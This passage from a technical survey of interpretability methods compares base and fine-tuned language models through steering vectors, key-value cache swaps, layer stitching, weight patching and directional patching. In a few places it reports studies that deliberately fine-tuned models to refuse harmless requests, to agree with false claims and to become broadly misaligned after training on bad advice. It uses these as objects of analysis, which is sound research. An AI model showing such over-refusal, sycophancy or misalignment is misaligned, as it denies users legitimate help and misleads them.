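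That pattern doesn't hold for every kind of training. The vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 7B kept 0.74 of their effect in the base model, while the base model's vectors kept only 0.32 in the mathematics version. The mathematics vectors scored −0.34 in the instruction-tuned 7B model, but this is a drop of about one percentage point, because that model's own vectors raised its accuracy only from 35.8% to 38.9%.

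Transfer also depends on the prompt. The Llama figures come from a test that used the same template for both models. When Sinii and colleagues used a different template for the instruction-tuned Llama, the transfer disappeared. With the base model's vectors, the tuned model's accuracy was 11.7%, compared with 11.8% without vectors and 26.1% with its own. The tuned model's vectors didn't help the base model either. An experimenter who used different templates for the two models could easily blame the vectors for a failure caused by the templates.

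Some of these vectors may carry over because they depend little on later layers. When Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of the Qwen mathematics model, its main effect was to make the response begin with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt instead of using the vector gave about three-quarters of the improvement. Any related model with a similar output matrix could respond to such a vector. Some of the gain may also come from making the model's word choices less random. The mathematics model without a vector scored 14.3% when Sinii and colleagues sampled each token according to its probability, and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token. The backtracking vector, however, doesn't raise the score of "wait" by itself and depends on later layers to produce backtracking.

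### When the vector is at fault

An insertion can fail because the vector is poor. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared ways of obtaining vectors for nine behaviours on 18 open models, most already instruction-tuned. The behaviours included answering in a given language, returning the last word of the input and applying a letter cipher. Gröger and colleagues extracted vectors in three ways, including the difference of averages that Ward and colleagues used, and tuned the strength of each. They also trained one constant vector per layer directly on examples of the behaviour.

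The trained vectors produced the behaviour with an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the best extracted vectors. For simple transformations of the input, the scores were 0.87 and 0.10. Both kinds of vector were inserted into the same models, so an experimenter who had tried only the extracted vectors would have wrongly concluded that the models could not produce most of the behaviours.

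Gröger and colleagues also measured how much a trained vector's effect depends on its exact length and direction. The vector kept at least 90% of its effect only between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length, and half between 0.61 and 1.86 times. Doubling the length of a working vector can therefore remove more than half of its effect. The effect was less sensitive to direction, with 90% of it remaining after a rotation of up to 34 degrees.

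Constant vectors were enough for a wide range of skills. On 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks, they averaged 0.746 accuracy, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unmodified models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that a model usually has the relevant ability before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly pushes it into a state where it uses that ability.

In a further test, they kept only the part of what each LoRA adds that stays the same for every input. This constant part retained 92% of the gain on transformations of the input, 88% on traits such as a language or persona, and 74% on two arbitrary rules, a cipher and a lookup table. The lower figure for arbitrary rules fits Zhou's experiment with codes, where fine-tuning also had to teach an association that meant nothing before training. But the reduction is modest, and vectors trained directly on the arbitrary rules did as well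 as LoRA.

A trained vector can also fail, and that failure is more informative. Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors to make OLMo-2-7B write in each of 42 non-Latin scripts, using intermediate versions of the model that its developers had published from successive points in pretraining. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 scripts and the vectors with only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors succeeded with 38 to 41. The training procedure could evidently find good vectors once the model could use them, so the early failures probably reflect something the model had not yet learned.

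Reasoning models provide a similar contrast. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had a base model write the answer to a mathematics problem while its reasoning version ran alongside it. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, a small dictionary classified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, and the researchers added a vector for that kind of step to the base model. They had trained these vectors, 5 to 15 per model, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token.

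The result depended on how the reasoning model was trained. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for their own correct answers, steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. For the largest of these models, steering raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. For another four models, trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, steering closed about 8% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for this group, which appears to include a fifth model that had both kinds of training.

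One of the four models trained by imitation is the model in the backtracking study. On the same school problems, its base model scored 45.6% without steering and 44.0% with it, while the reasoning model scored 94.3%. Steering gave no meaningful improvement on two harder problem sets either. These results make it less likely that the backtracking result came from a crude vector or from adding the vector at the wrong moments. They also suggest that the result may be typical of models trained by imitation, and that a model trained by reinforcement learning could behave differently.

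Venhoff and colleagues propose that imitation teaches a model reasoning steps it lacked, while reinforcement learning teaches it when to use the steps it already has. They acknowledge that the result could instead come from how they trained their vectors. Model size also matters, since steering closed 12% to 32% of the gap for the imitator with 32 billion parameters but almost none for the smallest.

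Timing mattered in their tests. When they steered at random positions, the share of the gap they closed fell from about 77% to 28% for the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, and below zero for one with 1.5 billion parameters. So steering at every token could fail even if steering in the same direction at the right moments would work.

### What a failed insertion rules out

A failed insertion shows only that this vector, at this layer, strength and timing, is not enough to produce the behaviour in this base model on these prompts. For backtracking, that still counts against the idea that fine-tuning only strengthened a signal the base model already responded to.

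A removal test is still needed to tell whether the fine-tune relies on the vector. Adding the vector to the fine-tune, as Ward and colleagues did, takes very little work and shows whether it has an effect there. If it has no effect in either model, the problem is most likely the vector itself.

The base model may be capable of the behaviour even if the insertion fails. To test this, the experimenter can train a vector in the base model at several layers and strengths, using the same prompt template as for the fine-tune. If the trained vector produces the behaviour, the base model is capable of it. This wouldn't show that the original candidate is the cause, because training can find a way to produce the behaviour that the fine-tune doesn't use. If the trained vector also fails, but LoRA on the same examples succeeds, there is a much stronger case that the base model lacks something.

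An experimenter can then locate the missing part with a hybrid of the two models. For backtracking, they would run the base model up to layer 10, add the vector there, and continue with the reasoning model's layers. If the hybrid backtracks more with the vector than without it, the missing part is above layer 10. They could replace the reasoning model's layers with the base model's, a few at a time, until the effect disappears, to find which layers are needed to use the vector.

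## Which parts of the prompt and the network carry the difference?

Besides dividing the network between early and late layers, an experimenter can build a hybrid by taking only certain token positions, certain attention heads, or what attention has stored about the prompt from the fine-tune. The experimenter can also transplant weights instead of activations. In these finer tests, much of the difference often comes from a few token positions, many of them after the user's text.

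### Objects in boxes

Copying activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version goes back to an early study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). It gave models a list of what seven boxes contained, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and had them complete a sentence about the contents of one box. Meta's Llama-7B (2023) was right 66% of the time, where guessing would give 14%. Two versions of it, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right 82% of the time, although they had been fine-tuned on arithmetic.

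In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads were enough for the task. Accuracy stayed at 66% with every other head fixed at its average output. The heads work in stages. Some gather information where the list mentions box F, others pick it up where the question mentions box F, and a further group carries it to the last token. This information is the position of the right object in the list. A final group, the "value fetchers", uses that position to attend to "apple" and retrieve it.

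With only the same 72 heads, Goat reached 73% and FLoat 72%, both higher than the full Llama-7B. They needed more heads to reach 82%. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original circuit.

To find out which stage had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran the same prompt through both models and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, a method they called *cross-model activation patching*. They report that patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B's performance to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that pass on the position also improved it greatly.

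The second result is more informative about the base model. The value fetchers write almost directly into the answer, so copying their output is close to copying the answer itself. The position heads act earlier, so Llama-7B's own value fetchers still had to use the position heads' copied output. They did so successfully, which suggests that the base model's value fetchers already worked and that fine-tuning gave them a better signal.

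The study is now mainly of historical interest. It used one task with a one-word answer and patched only from the fine-tuned model into the base model, so it tested sufficiency but not necessity. Later experiments patch in both directions and cover whole responses.

### What a model stores about the prompt

In attention, the model computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* for each token. How well the current token's query matches an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value the current token receives. Earlier tokens' keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so the model computes them once and stores them in the *key-value cache*, or KV cache. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through this cache.

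Fine-tuned weights affect both how the model processes the prompt and how it generates the answer. Swapping the cache separates these effects. If the base model generates an answer from the fine-tuned model's cache, the fine-tuned weights affect only the processing of the prompt. In the reverse swap, they affect only the generation of the answer.

Loos and Eberle ran both swaps on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model separately on twelve behaviours:

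- **Conventions:** always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the final number.
- **Dispositions:** agreeing with false claims, and misalignment that spreads from bad medical, financial or sports advice.
- **Skills:** extracting records in the data format JSON, converting sentences into labelled trees (semantic parsing), and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

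They patched the cache over three ranges of tokens: every prompt token except the last, the whole prompt, and the whole prompt plus each answer token as the model produced it. Each rate is based on 860 to 3,000 responses.

The conventions generally transferred to the base model with the cache, though lowercase writing on Qwen2.5, the weakest case, levelled off at about 48%. The dispositions transferred substantially once the patch covered at least the whole prompt. On Qwen2.5, the model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model never did. With the fine-tune's cache, the base model reached 4.8% at the largest extent, a share restored of 0.67, though rates this low make the share imprecise. The skills mostly didn't transfer, but phonetic transcription did partially.

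The reverse swap mirrored this. With the base model's cache, the fine-tunes lost most of the conventions and dispositions but largely kept the skills. Loos and Eberle sort the behaviours by the outcomes of both tests:

| | Fine-tune loses the behaviour with the base model's cache | Fine-tune keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model shows the behaviour with the fine-tune's cache** | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
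| **Base model doesn't show it** | Misalignment on Qwen, when the patch leaves out the last prompt token | JSON, semantic parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

Llama's step-by-step reasoning is in a cell of its own at least partly because the base model already did it at a noticeable rate. Without the last prompt token, the cache was necessary for misalignment but not sufficient, which is the case at the lower left. Adding that one token moved the behaviour to the upper left.

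The base model can already answer in German, so the stored prompt only has to trigger that behaviour. The semantic parser, however, has to choose among 117 intent labels and 77 slot labels that appear only in its fine-tuning data. Loos and Eberle suggest that, for behaviours that move with the cache, this kind of fine-tuning may act like a steering vector written into the prompt's representations, which would fit the success of Gröger and colleagues' constant vectors.

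The cache could carry skills in principle. Loos and Eberle cite work that trained keys and values for reasoning tasks and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning. Their own result therefore concerns where ordinary fine-tuning puts a skill. Some of the skill results also involve damage to the model's output. When the semantic parser used the base model's keys and values for both the prompt and its own answer, 17% to 41% of its responses ended in repetition loops. If a removal test counted only correct answers, these loops would look like a loss of the skill, although they may be mainly a breakdown in text generation.

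### A few tokens do most of the work

To see which prompt tokens matter, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time. At each step they compared the hybrid's next-word predictions with those of both models. If D_B is the KL divergence from the base model and D_F the divergence from the fine-tune, the score is

s = D_B / (D_B + D_F)

A score of 0 means the hybrid predicts like the base model, and 1 means it predicts like the fine-tune. If D_B is 3 and D_F is 1, the score is 0.75.

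When the fine-tune's cache was patched into the base model on Qwen2.5, the score for several behaviours rose quickly within the system prompt, the fixed text that opens the conversation, with jumps at template tokens, the word "Qwen" and the comma after it. Extending the patch through the user's message usually changed the score little. The template tokens between that message and the answer shifted it again, by a large amount for the dispositions. Qwen3.5 ran without a system prompt, and almost the whole shift for conventions and dispositions came at the template tokens just before the answer. When the patch covered everything up to the end of the user's message, the score was still only 0.02 to 0.17.

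These positions hold the same tokens in every training example, whereas the user's words vary, so a change learned at these positions can help with all the examples at once. The result agrees with that of the template-token patch in Gemma, although Gemma's chat training was far broader. An experimenter who patched only the user's message could easily conclude that the fine-tuned model reads prompts as the base model does.

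Loos and Eberle acknowledge that the score also responds to movement away from both models. A badly damaged hybrid with a divergence of 10 from each would score 0.5 and look halfway transformed. In this study, however, the behaviour rates at the three patch extents generally agree with the curves.

*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), cited by Loos and Eberle, restored alignment in misaligned fine-tunes by patching in the base model's cache for all positions before the user's question. It also reduced the spread of misalignment by penalising changes to the keys and values at template positions during training. The second result links those positions to how the misalignment arises during training, which patching a finished model can't do.

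### Stronger training makes the cache less necessary

All of these fine-tunes used LoRA at one fairly low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate for the German-speaking Qwen2.5 and patched every prompt token except the last.

| Training | Base model with the fine-tune's cache: German answers | Fine-tune with the base model's cache: German answers |
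|---|---|---|
| LoRA, learning rate 0.00001 | 78–97% | about 0% |
| LoRA, 0.0001 | 78–97% | 64% |
| LoRA, 0.0002 | 78–97% | 86% |
| All weights, 0.00002 | 72% | 92% |
| All weights, 0.00003 | 21% | 97% |

The 78–97% range covers all the LoRA runs. The rows for training all the weights use learning rates at the top of the range that Loos and Eberle tried for that method.

At the lowest rate shown, the cache is both sufficient and necessary. With stronger LoRA training it is still sufficient but no longer necessary, since the fine-tune answers in German without it. After the strongest training of all the weights, the cache has little effect in either test, and the weights produce German while the model writes. The same behaviour in one model can therefore fall in three different cells of the table, depending on the training, with no visible change in the behaviour.

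Multiplying the learning rate by about 7.7 made the LoRA curve match the curve for training all the weights, so the two methods differ mainly in strength. The rank of the LoRA correction mattered only at a higher learning rate. At 0.00005, 10–17% of answers stayed in German on the base model's cache for ranks up to 8, compared with 65% for rank 512.

When all the weights were trained at a learning rate of 0.00001, the conventions that Loos and Eberle tested on Qwen2.5 and Llama survived on the base model's cache in 62–100% of answers, compared with 0–47% for LoRA. Agreement with false claims survived in 45–80%, compared with 9–24%. The result for misalignment was less clear, because the fine-tunes gave misaligned answers only 5–8% of the time, which fell to at most 2% with the base model's cache. The division between conventions in the cache and skills in the weights is therefore best supported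 for light LoRA training of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Commercial assistants go through much heavier training, so a cache swap may not remove their habits as easily.

### Exchanging layers between stages of training

To study broader training, Laubrock used OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, two 32-layer models whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. He compared the base version of each with the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The task was again to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI.

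His measure, *d′*, is zero at chance and negative when the model scores human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. It uses the difference in log-probability between the two possible answers, so it can detect a preference even when the model gives the same answer to every text.

He then stitched the two versions together at different layers. The table gives d′ on 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

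| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base | SFT | +0.59 (8 base layers) | −0.01 (16 base layers) |
| SFT | Base | −0.50 (8 SFT layers) | −0.48 (6 SFT layers) |

The lower layers determine whether performance declines. In Apertus, eight lower layers from the base model restore its performance, even though the other 24 layers come from the SFT version. In OLMo 2, six lower layers from the SFT version are enough to reproduce the full decline. This differs from the usual finding that fine-tuning changes the late layers most.

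Some hybrids score outside the range of the two models they came from. Apertus with eight SFT layers at the bottom scores −0.50, far below the SFT model's −0.04. With one SFT layer at the bottom, it scores +0.73, better than either original model. On these summaries, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids were reliably outside the range.

A hybrid can overshoot, giving a share restored above 1, because its two halves fit together badly, so a share above 1 is not necessarily a sign of an unusually successful transplant. Laubrock checked for this by stitching the same models on statements of fact, which both versions judged about equally well, and 27 of 28 hybrids stayed within or close to the range. But those judgments were far from chance, while the judgments of textbook summaries were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. The proper control would be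 a judgment near chance that training left unchanged, and Laubrock notes that he didn't run one. The stitching therefore shows that the early layers' weights are enough to carry the difference into the other network, but not that these layers compute it.

On short chat messages, base layers at the bottom still removed all or most of the effect of training, but producing the effect took sixteen SFT layers instead of eight.

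### Before, inside and after the text

Stitching exchanges all positions at once. Laubrock also exchanged activations at one layer for selected parts of the prompt. The prompt starts with an instruction, followed by the text to judge, the question and the cue "Antwort:" ("Answer:").

At layer 16, swapping the activations at the text's own tokens changed almost nothing in either model, while swapping those after the text accounted for the whole difference. Inserting the base model's activations at these later positions raised the SFT version of Apertus from −0.04 to +0.41, close to the base model's +0.43. The reverse swap lowered the Apertus base model from +0.43 to −0.42, again overshooting the target, with a share restored of about 1.8. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. In both models, the positions after the text carried the change from about layer 14 onward.

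When Laubrock moved the text's activations into the Apertus base model, they carried 22–46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12. In OLMo 2, they carried none at any layer. The instruction before the text contributed in both models, carrying 34–48% of the difference at layers 6 to 10 of the OLMo 2 base model. That instruction mentions the choice between a person and an AI, so both models process the text with that choice already in context.

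By layer 16, attention in earlier layers has already moved information from the recipient model's own activations on the text to the tokens after it. Replacing the text's activations at that layer can't change this information, so a weak effect doesn't show that the text's activations stop mattering after layer 14. For the same reason, a successful patch on the tokens after the text transfers everything those positions have gathered so far. It shows where the difference is at that layer, but the computation that produced it may have happened elsewhere.

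Other measurements support the view that the end of the prompt changed most. Laubrock trained simple classifiers to recognise AI-written texts from one version's activations and tested them on the other version's. The classifiers lost little accuracy at the text's tokens, but in the upper layers they lost a lot at the last prompt token. However, many classifiers at the text's tokens were close to perfect, so a modest change there couldn't have shown up in their accuracy.

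### A change that moves through the prompt

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved the answers to the negated statements mentioned earlier instead of harming them. The SFT version of Apertus reached the maximum possible d′, while its base model scored below chance. Laubrock repeated the exchange at twelve layers with 100 pairs of true and false statements. The table shows how much of OLMo 2's improvement the base model gained from the SFT version's activations.

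| Layer | Activations at the statement | Activations after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The improvement first appears mainly in the statement's activations, then moves to the positions after the statement. From layer 20 onward, the statement's activations carry none of it. At layer 12, transplanting only the statement's activations gave the base model most of the improvement, so its later layers could already use a correctly represented negation. In the terms of the small flattery model, fine-tuning repaired the signal, and the base model already had the reader.

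Fine-tuning seems to have changed how Apertus uses the statement more than how it represents it. The activations of the statement carried at most 23% of the improvement at any layer, while the activations after it carried 96% by layer 10. Two Gemma 3 models fell in between. In the larger, Gemma 3 12B, the activations of the words before the statement carried 90% at layer 16 of 48. The Gemma figures are less reliable because the base models seldom gave either of the two permitted answers.

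The same improvement can therefore arise at different places in models of similar size. Patching only layer 16 would have missed this, because OLMo 2 and Apertus look alike there and the difference between them shows only at layers 10 to 14.

Laubrock also ran a training experiment to test what determines the direction of the change. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some versions added about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. With correct labels, d′ on newspaper articles from another source rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 for random labels. On chat messages it fell to −0.58, because signs of AI authorship in news tend to indicate human authorship in chats. Classifiers trained on the text's own tokens still transferred almost perfectly between the base model and these fine-tunes, and the loss again came at the last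 prompt token. In this experiment, training on one kind of judgment mainly changed how the model turned information from the text into an answer.

That doesn't explain the decline after the official fine-tuning. A version fine-tuned only on ordinary conversations behaved much like the base model, but it used about 2% of the official data and LoRA instead of training all the weights.

### Where the weights changed

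Activation patching can make a component look important even if training never changed it. Sun and colleagues developed *weight patching* to tell these components apart from those that training changed. They copy a component's weights, rather than its output, from the fine-tuned model into the base model, then run the prompt so that the component processes the base model's own activations.

A component with a single weight w and a single input x shows the difference. Its output is w·x, and the gap between the two models' outputs splits into two parts:

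w_F·x_F − w_B·x_B = (w_F − w_B)·x_B + w_F·(x_F − x_B)

Activation patching transplants the whole difference in a component's output between the two models. Weight patching transplants only the part that comes from the change in the component's own weights. Suppose a component multiplies its input by a weight that training left at 2, but an earlier layer now supplies an input of 4 instead of 1. Activation patching raises the output from 2 to 8, and weight patching does nothing, because the component is passing on a change that training made in an earlier layer.

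Weight patching has a blind spot in the other direction. If training raised the weight from 0 to 2 so that the component could read a new signal, but the base model doesn't produce that signal, then x_B is 0 and so is the first part. The patch shows no effect even though the weight change matters, which is again the problem of a reader without its signal.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They used six formatting instructions, such as writing without commas, and scored each patch by how far it restored the direction that represents the instruction in the middle layers. For the task of answering in capital letters, activation patching pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed much more to MLP neurons in early layers. The two lists of top components overlapped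 little.

This fits their explanation that restoring the middle heads helped so little because early neurons create the instruction signal and the heads only pass it on. They add that later neurons turn the signal into text.

To check the link, Sun and colleagues traced which earlier neurons supply the 20 most important heads found by activation patching. On the 3-billion-parameter model, weight patching had also found an average of 35% of the traced neurons, and 54% for the head with the best match. Two short, unrelated lists would share far fewer in a model with over 200,000 such neurons. Some of the overlap may be an artifact of the method, because both scores use the same weight changes and the same measure of the instruction signal. There is stronger evidence from copying only the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model, where the set chosen by weight patching consistently recovered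 more of the instruction-following than the set chosen by activation patching.

Patching every neuron one at a time took about 25 hours in the 3-billion-parameter model and about 20 days in the 13-billion-parameter one. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate each effect by multiplying the weight change by the gradient of the score, which takes seconds. The estimate agrees with the full method on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the small model but only 49% in the large one.

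For attention heads, the weight-patching analysis replaces only the query and output weights, because heads in these models can share their key and value weights. A fine-tune that mainly changed how heads write keys and values to the cache might therefore look almost unchanged in this analysis. Testing one component at a time can also miss effects that depend on a group of components. Disabling a fairly small set of early neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron in the set accounted for the behaviour.

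## When does a transplant produce an effect that the fine-tuning did not cause?

A successful insertion shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses that direction. Steering is especially weak evidence of use because the experimenter chooses the steering strength.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, and the later layers of both models compute a flattery score from them:

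score = max(0, x − 10) + y

The model flatters the user if the score is above 5. Fine-tuning raised x from 1 to 2 and y from 0 to 6.

| Run | Activation (x, y) | Score | Flatters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (1, 0) | 0 | no |
| Fine-tune | (2, 6) | 6 | yes |
| Base model with 20 added to x | (21, 0) | 11 | yes |
| Base model with the fine-tune's x | (2, 0) | 0 | no |
| Fine-tune with the base model's x | (1, 6) | 6 | yes |

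Steering along x makes the base model flatter people, and fine-tuning did change x, but the fine-tuned model flatters people only because of y. The last two rows show this because x moves by 1 in them, the same amount as in fine-tuning, instead of by 20.

### A patch that wakes an idle pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch along one direction can work through a normally inactive pathway. This can happen even though the replacement value comes from a real run, which makes patching look safer than steering.

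In another example, the activation is (x, y), and the later layers ignore x and produce flattery if y is above 2. The base model's activation is (−2, 1) and the fine-tune's is (2, 1). The fine-tune does flatter people, but because some other component changed. Makelov and colleagues would call x *causally disconnected*, because no value of x affects the output. They would call y *dormant*, because it could affect the output but has the same value in both runs.

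Patching x alone changes nothing, and neither does patching y alone or the whole activation. Now patch along the diagonal, d = (0.71, 0.71), with the formula for patching a single direction:

difference between the activations: (2, 1) − (−2, 1) = (4, 0)

component of the difference along d: 4 × 0.71 = 2.83

patched activation: (−2, 1) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 3)

The base model now flatters the user because y is 3, although neither model ever produces that value on its own. The difference in x determined the size of the edit, and because the edit was along the diagonal, half of that difference became a change in y.

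If d makes an angle θ with the x-axis, the patch changes y by 4 · cos θ · sin θ. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the direction with the strongest effect would find the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two kinds of direction is also the best choice in the general case. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, is a search of this type that uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch changes the model's answers most in the intended way. The average difference between the models would instead point along x, where patching would do nothing. The risk of producing an effect that fine-tuning did not cause is therefore greatest for directions that an experimenter trained or selected for their effect.

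Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence as Zhang and Nanda ("Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"). Part of the network signals whether the repeated name came first or second. They ran DAS at layer 8, both in the residual stream and inside the MLP, patching between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers, which a matrix maps to the 768 numbers added to the residual stream. This matrix discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so the MLP has many disconnected directions.

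The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Patch | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer, yet DAS found a direction inside it that seems to carry much of the signal. Most of that direction's effect disappears when the part disconnected from later layers is removed. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from every later layer, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three most relevant attention heads don't read. There, patching the whole stream, the direction, or the direction without that part has similar effects.

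The researchers tested the direction on sentences with new names and wording, so overfitting can't explain the MLP result. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP had learned. They expect similar directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking how the network writes and reads any direction found there.

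The same mechanism may explain why ROME, a method that overwrites one fact with a small correction to an MLP layer's weights, also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. The intervention stopped working once they removed the disconnected part of that direction. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

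Passing both the insertion and removal tests does not rule out this mechanism. Makelov and colleagues use a toy network with three internal numbers (a, b, c), which copies its input into a and c, leaves b at 0, and outputs 2b + c. Only c carries the signal to the output. Suppose the base model's activation is (1, 0, 1), which gives an output of 1, and the fine-tune's is (5, 0, 5), which gives 5. Patching the base model along the diagonal between a and b changes its activation to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The reverse patch changes the fine-tune's activation to (3, −2, 5), and the output becomes 1. Both shares are 1.0, even though the patched direction doesn't include c.

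The value of b is 0 in both models but 2 or −2 after the patches, which suggests that the fine-tuning did not cause the effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) advises researchers to report how far an intervention moves activations from natural ones and to test the intervention in several contexts. In one of its examples, an edit has no effect when a context value is below 0.75 but flips the output when it is above 0.75.

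Limiting the size of the edit wouldn't help. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that an edit along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the activations, so an edit of ordinary size can activate a dormant pathway. The paper compares the edit with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. This comparison detects the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2, but not with the diagonal in the toy network, where the whole patch also gives 5 because it includes c.

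### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part. On this view, the DAS results reflect a fact about the network's geometry.

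They support this with a calculation on the toy network, where the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check that Makelov and colleagues proposed would reject the correct direction.

The calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. If the experimenter rescales it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes, but so does the misleading diagonal. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction affects its output, and the check can't separate good candidates from bad ones. The check is more useful for the MLP in GPT-2, whose matrix has 768 outputs.

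Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The MLP patch reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, because the preference is measured from logits and can fall by 50% with no visible change in behaviour. Makelov and colleagues defend this measure because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components that each shifted the preference by half its original size would together change the answer.

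In another experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction can work just by writing the one answer it was trained to produce, and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

A later experiment by Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, shows that this risk exists even with many training examples. They gave three models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and trained a small set of directions to switch the answer. The directions worked almost perfectly in every model on new examples with the same two words, but had almost no effect with a different pair of words. In Gemma 3 4B, directions trained on two pairs of words at once worked perfectly on both pairs, but changed at most 1% of answers for "fox" and "owl". The directions apparently represented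 particular words, not the choice between the rule's two outcomes.

Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no agreed definition of a true explanation. The MLP could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel each other, and patching along one direction would separate them. They think this is unlikely, partly because they got the same result with random weights and partly because almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

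Whether "illusion" is the right word matters little for transplants. Wu and colleagues also found that the MLP layers contain almost no information about the order of the names, so an experimenter who traced the behaviour to that MLP would be wrong on either account.

### Crowded features and misleading scores

Even steering with an ordinary dictionary feature may test more than that feature, because pushing the activation along one feature's direction also moves it along any other feature direction that is not perpendicular to the first. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 10 along one moves the activation by 4 along the other.

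Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether having many close neighbours affects how easily a feature steers a model. In each setting, they chose 75 to 300 features related to refusal and found the smallest strength at which each feature raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours generally needed less strength. The rank correlation between this crowding and the strength needed was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

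Khan and colleagues explain that the neighbours often promote the same behaviour and add to the steering effect. This is plausible, but a correlation between crowding and strength doesn't measure what the neighbours contribute. Crowding helped to rank the features but hardly predicted the strength needed, and the pattern disappeared at layer 24 of the 2B model. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted only whether a feature could steer the model.

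If the explanation is right, an insertion test can attribute to one feature an effect that a group of features produces together. The fine-tuning might have strengthened only that feature, while steering also activates neighbouring features that the fine-tuning did not change. To check, an experimenter could run the dictionary on the steered activations and compare the neighbours' strengths with their strengths in the fine-tuned model.

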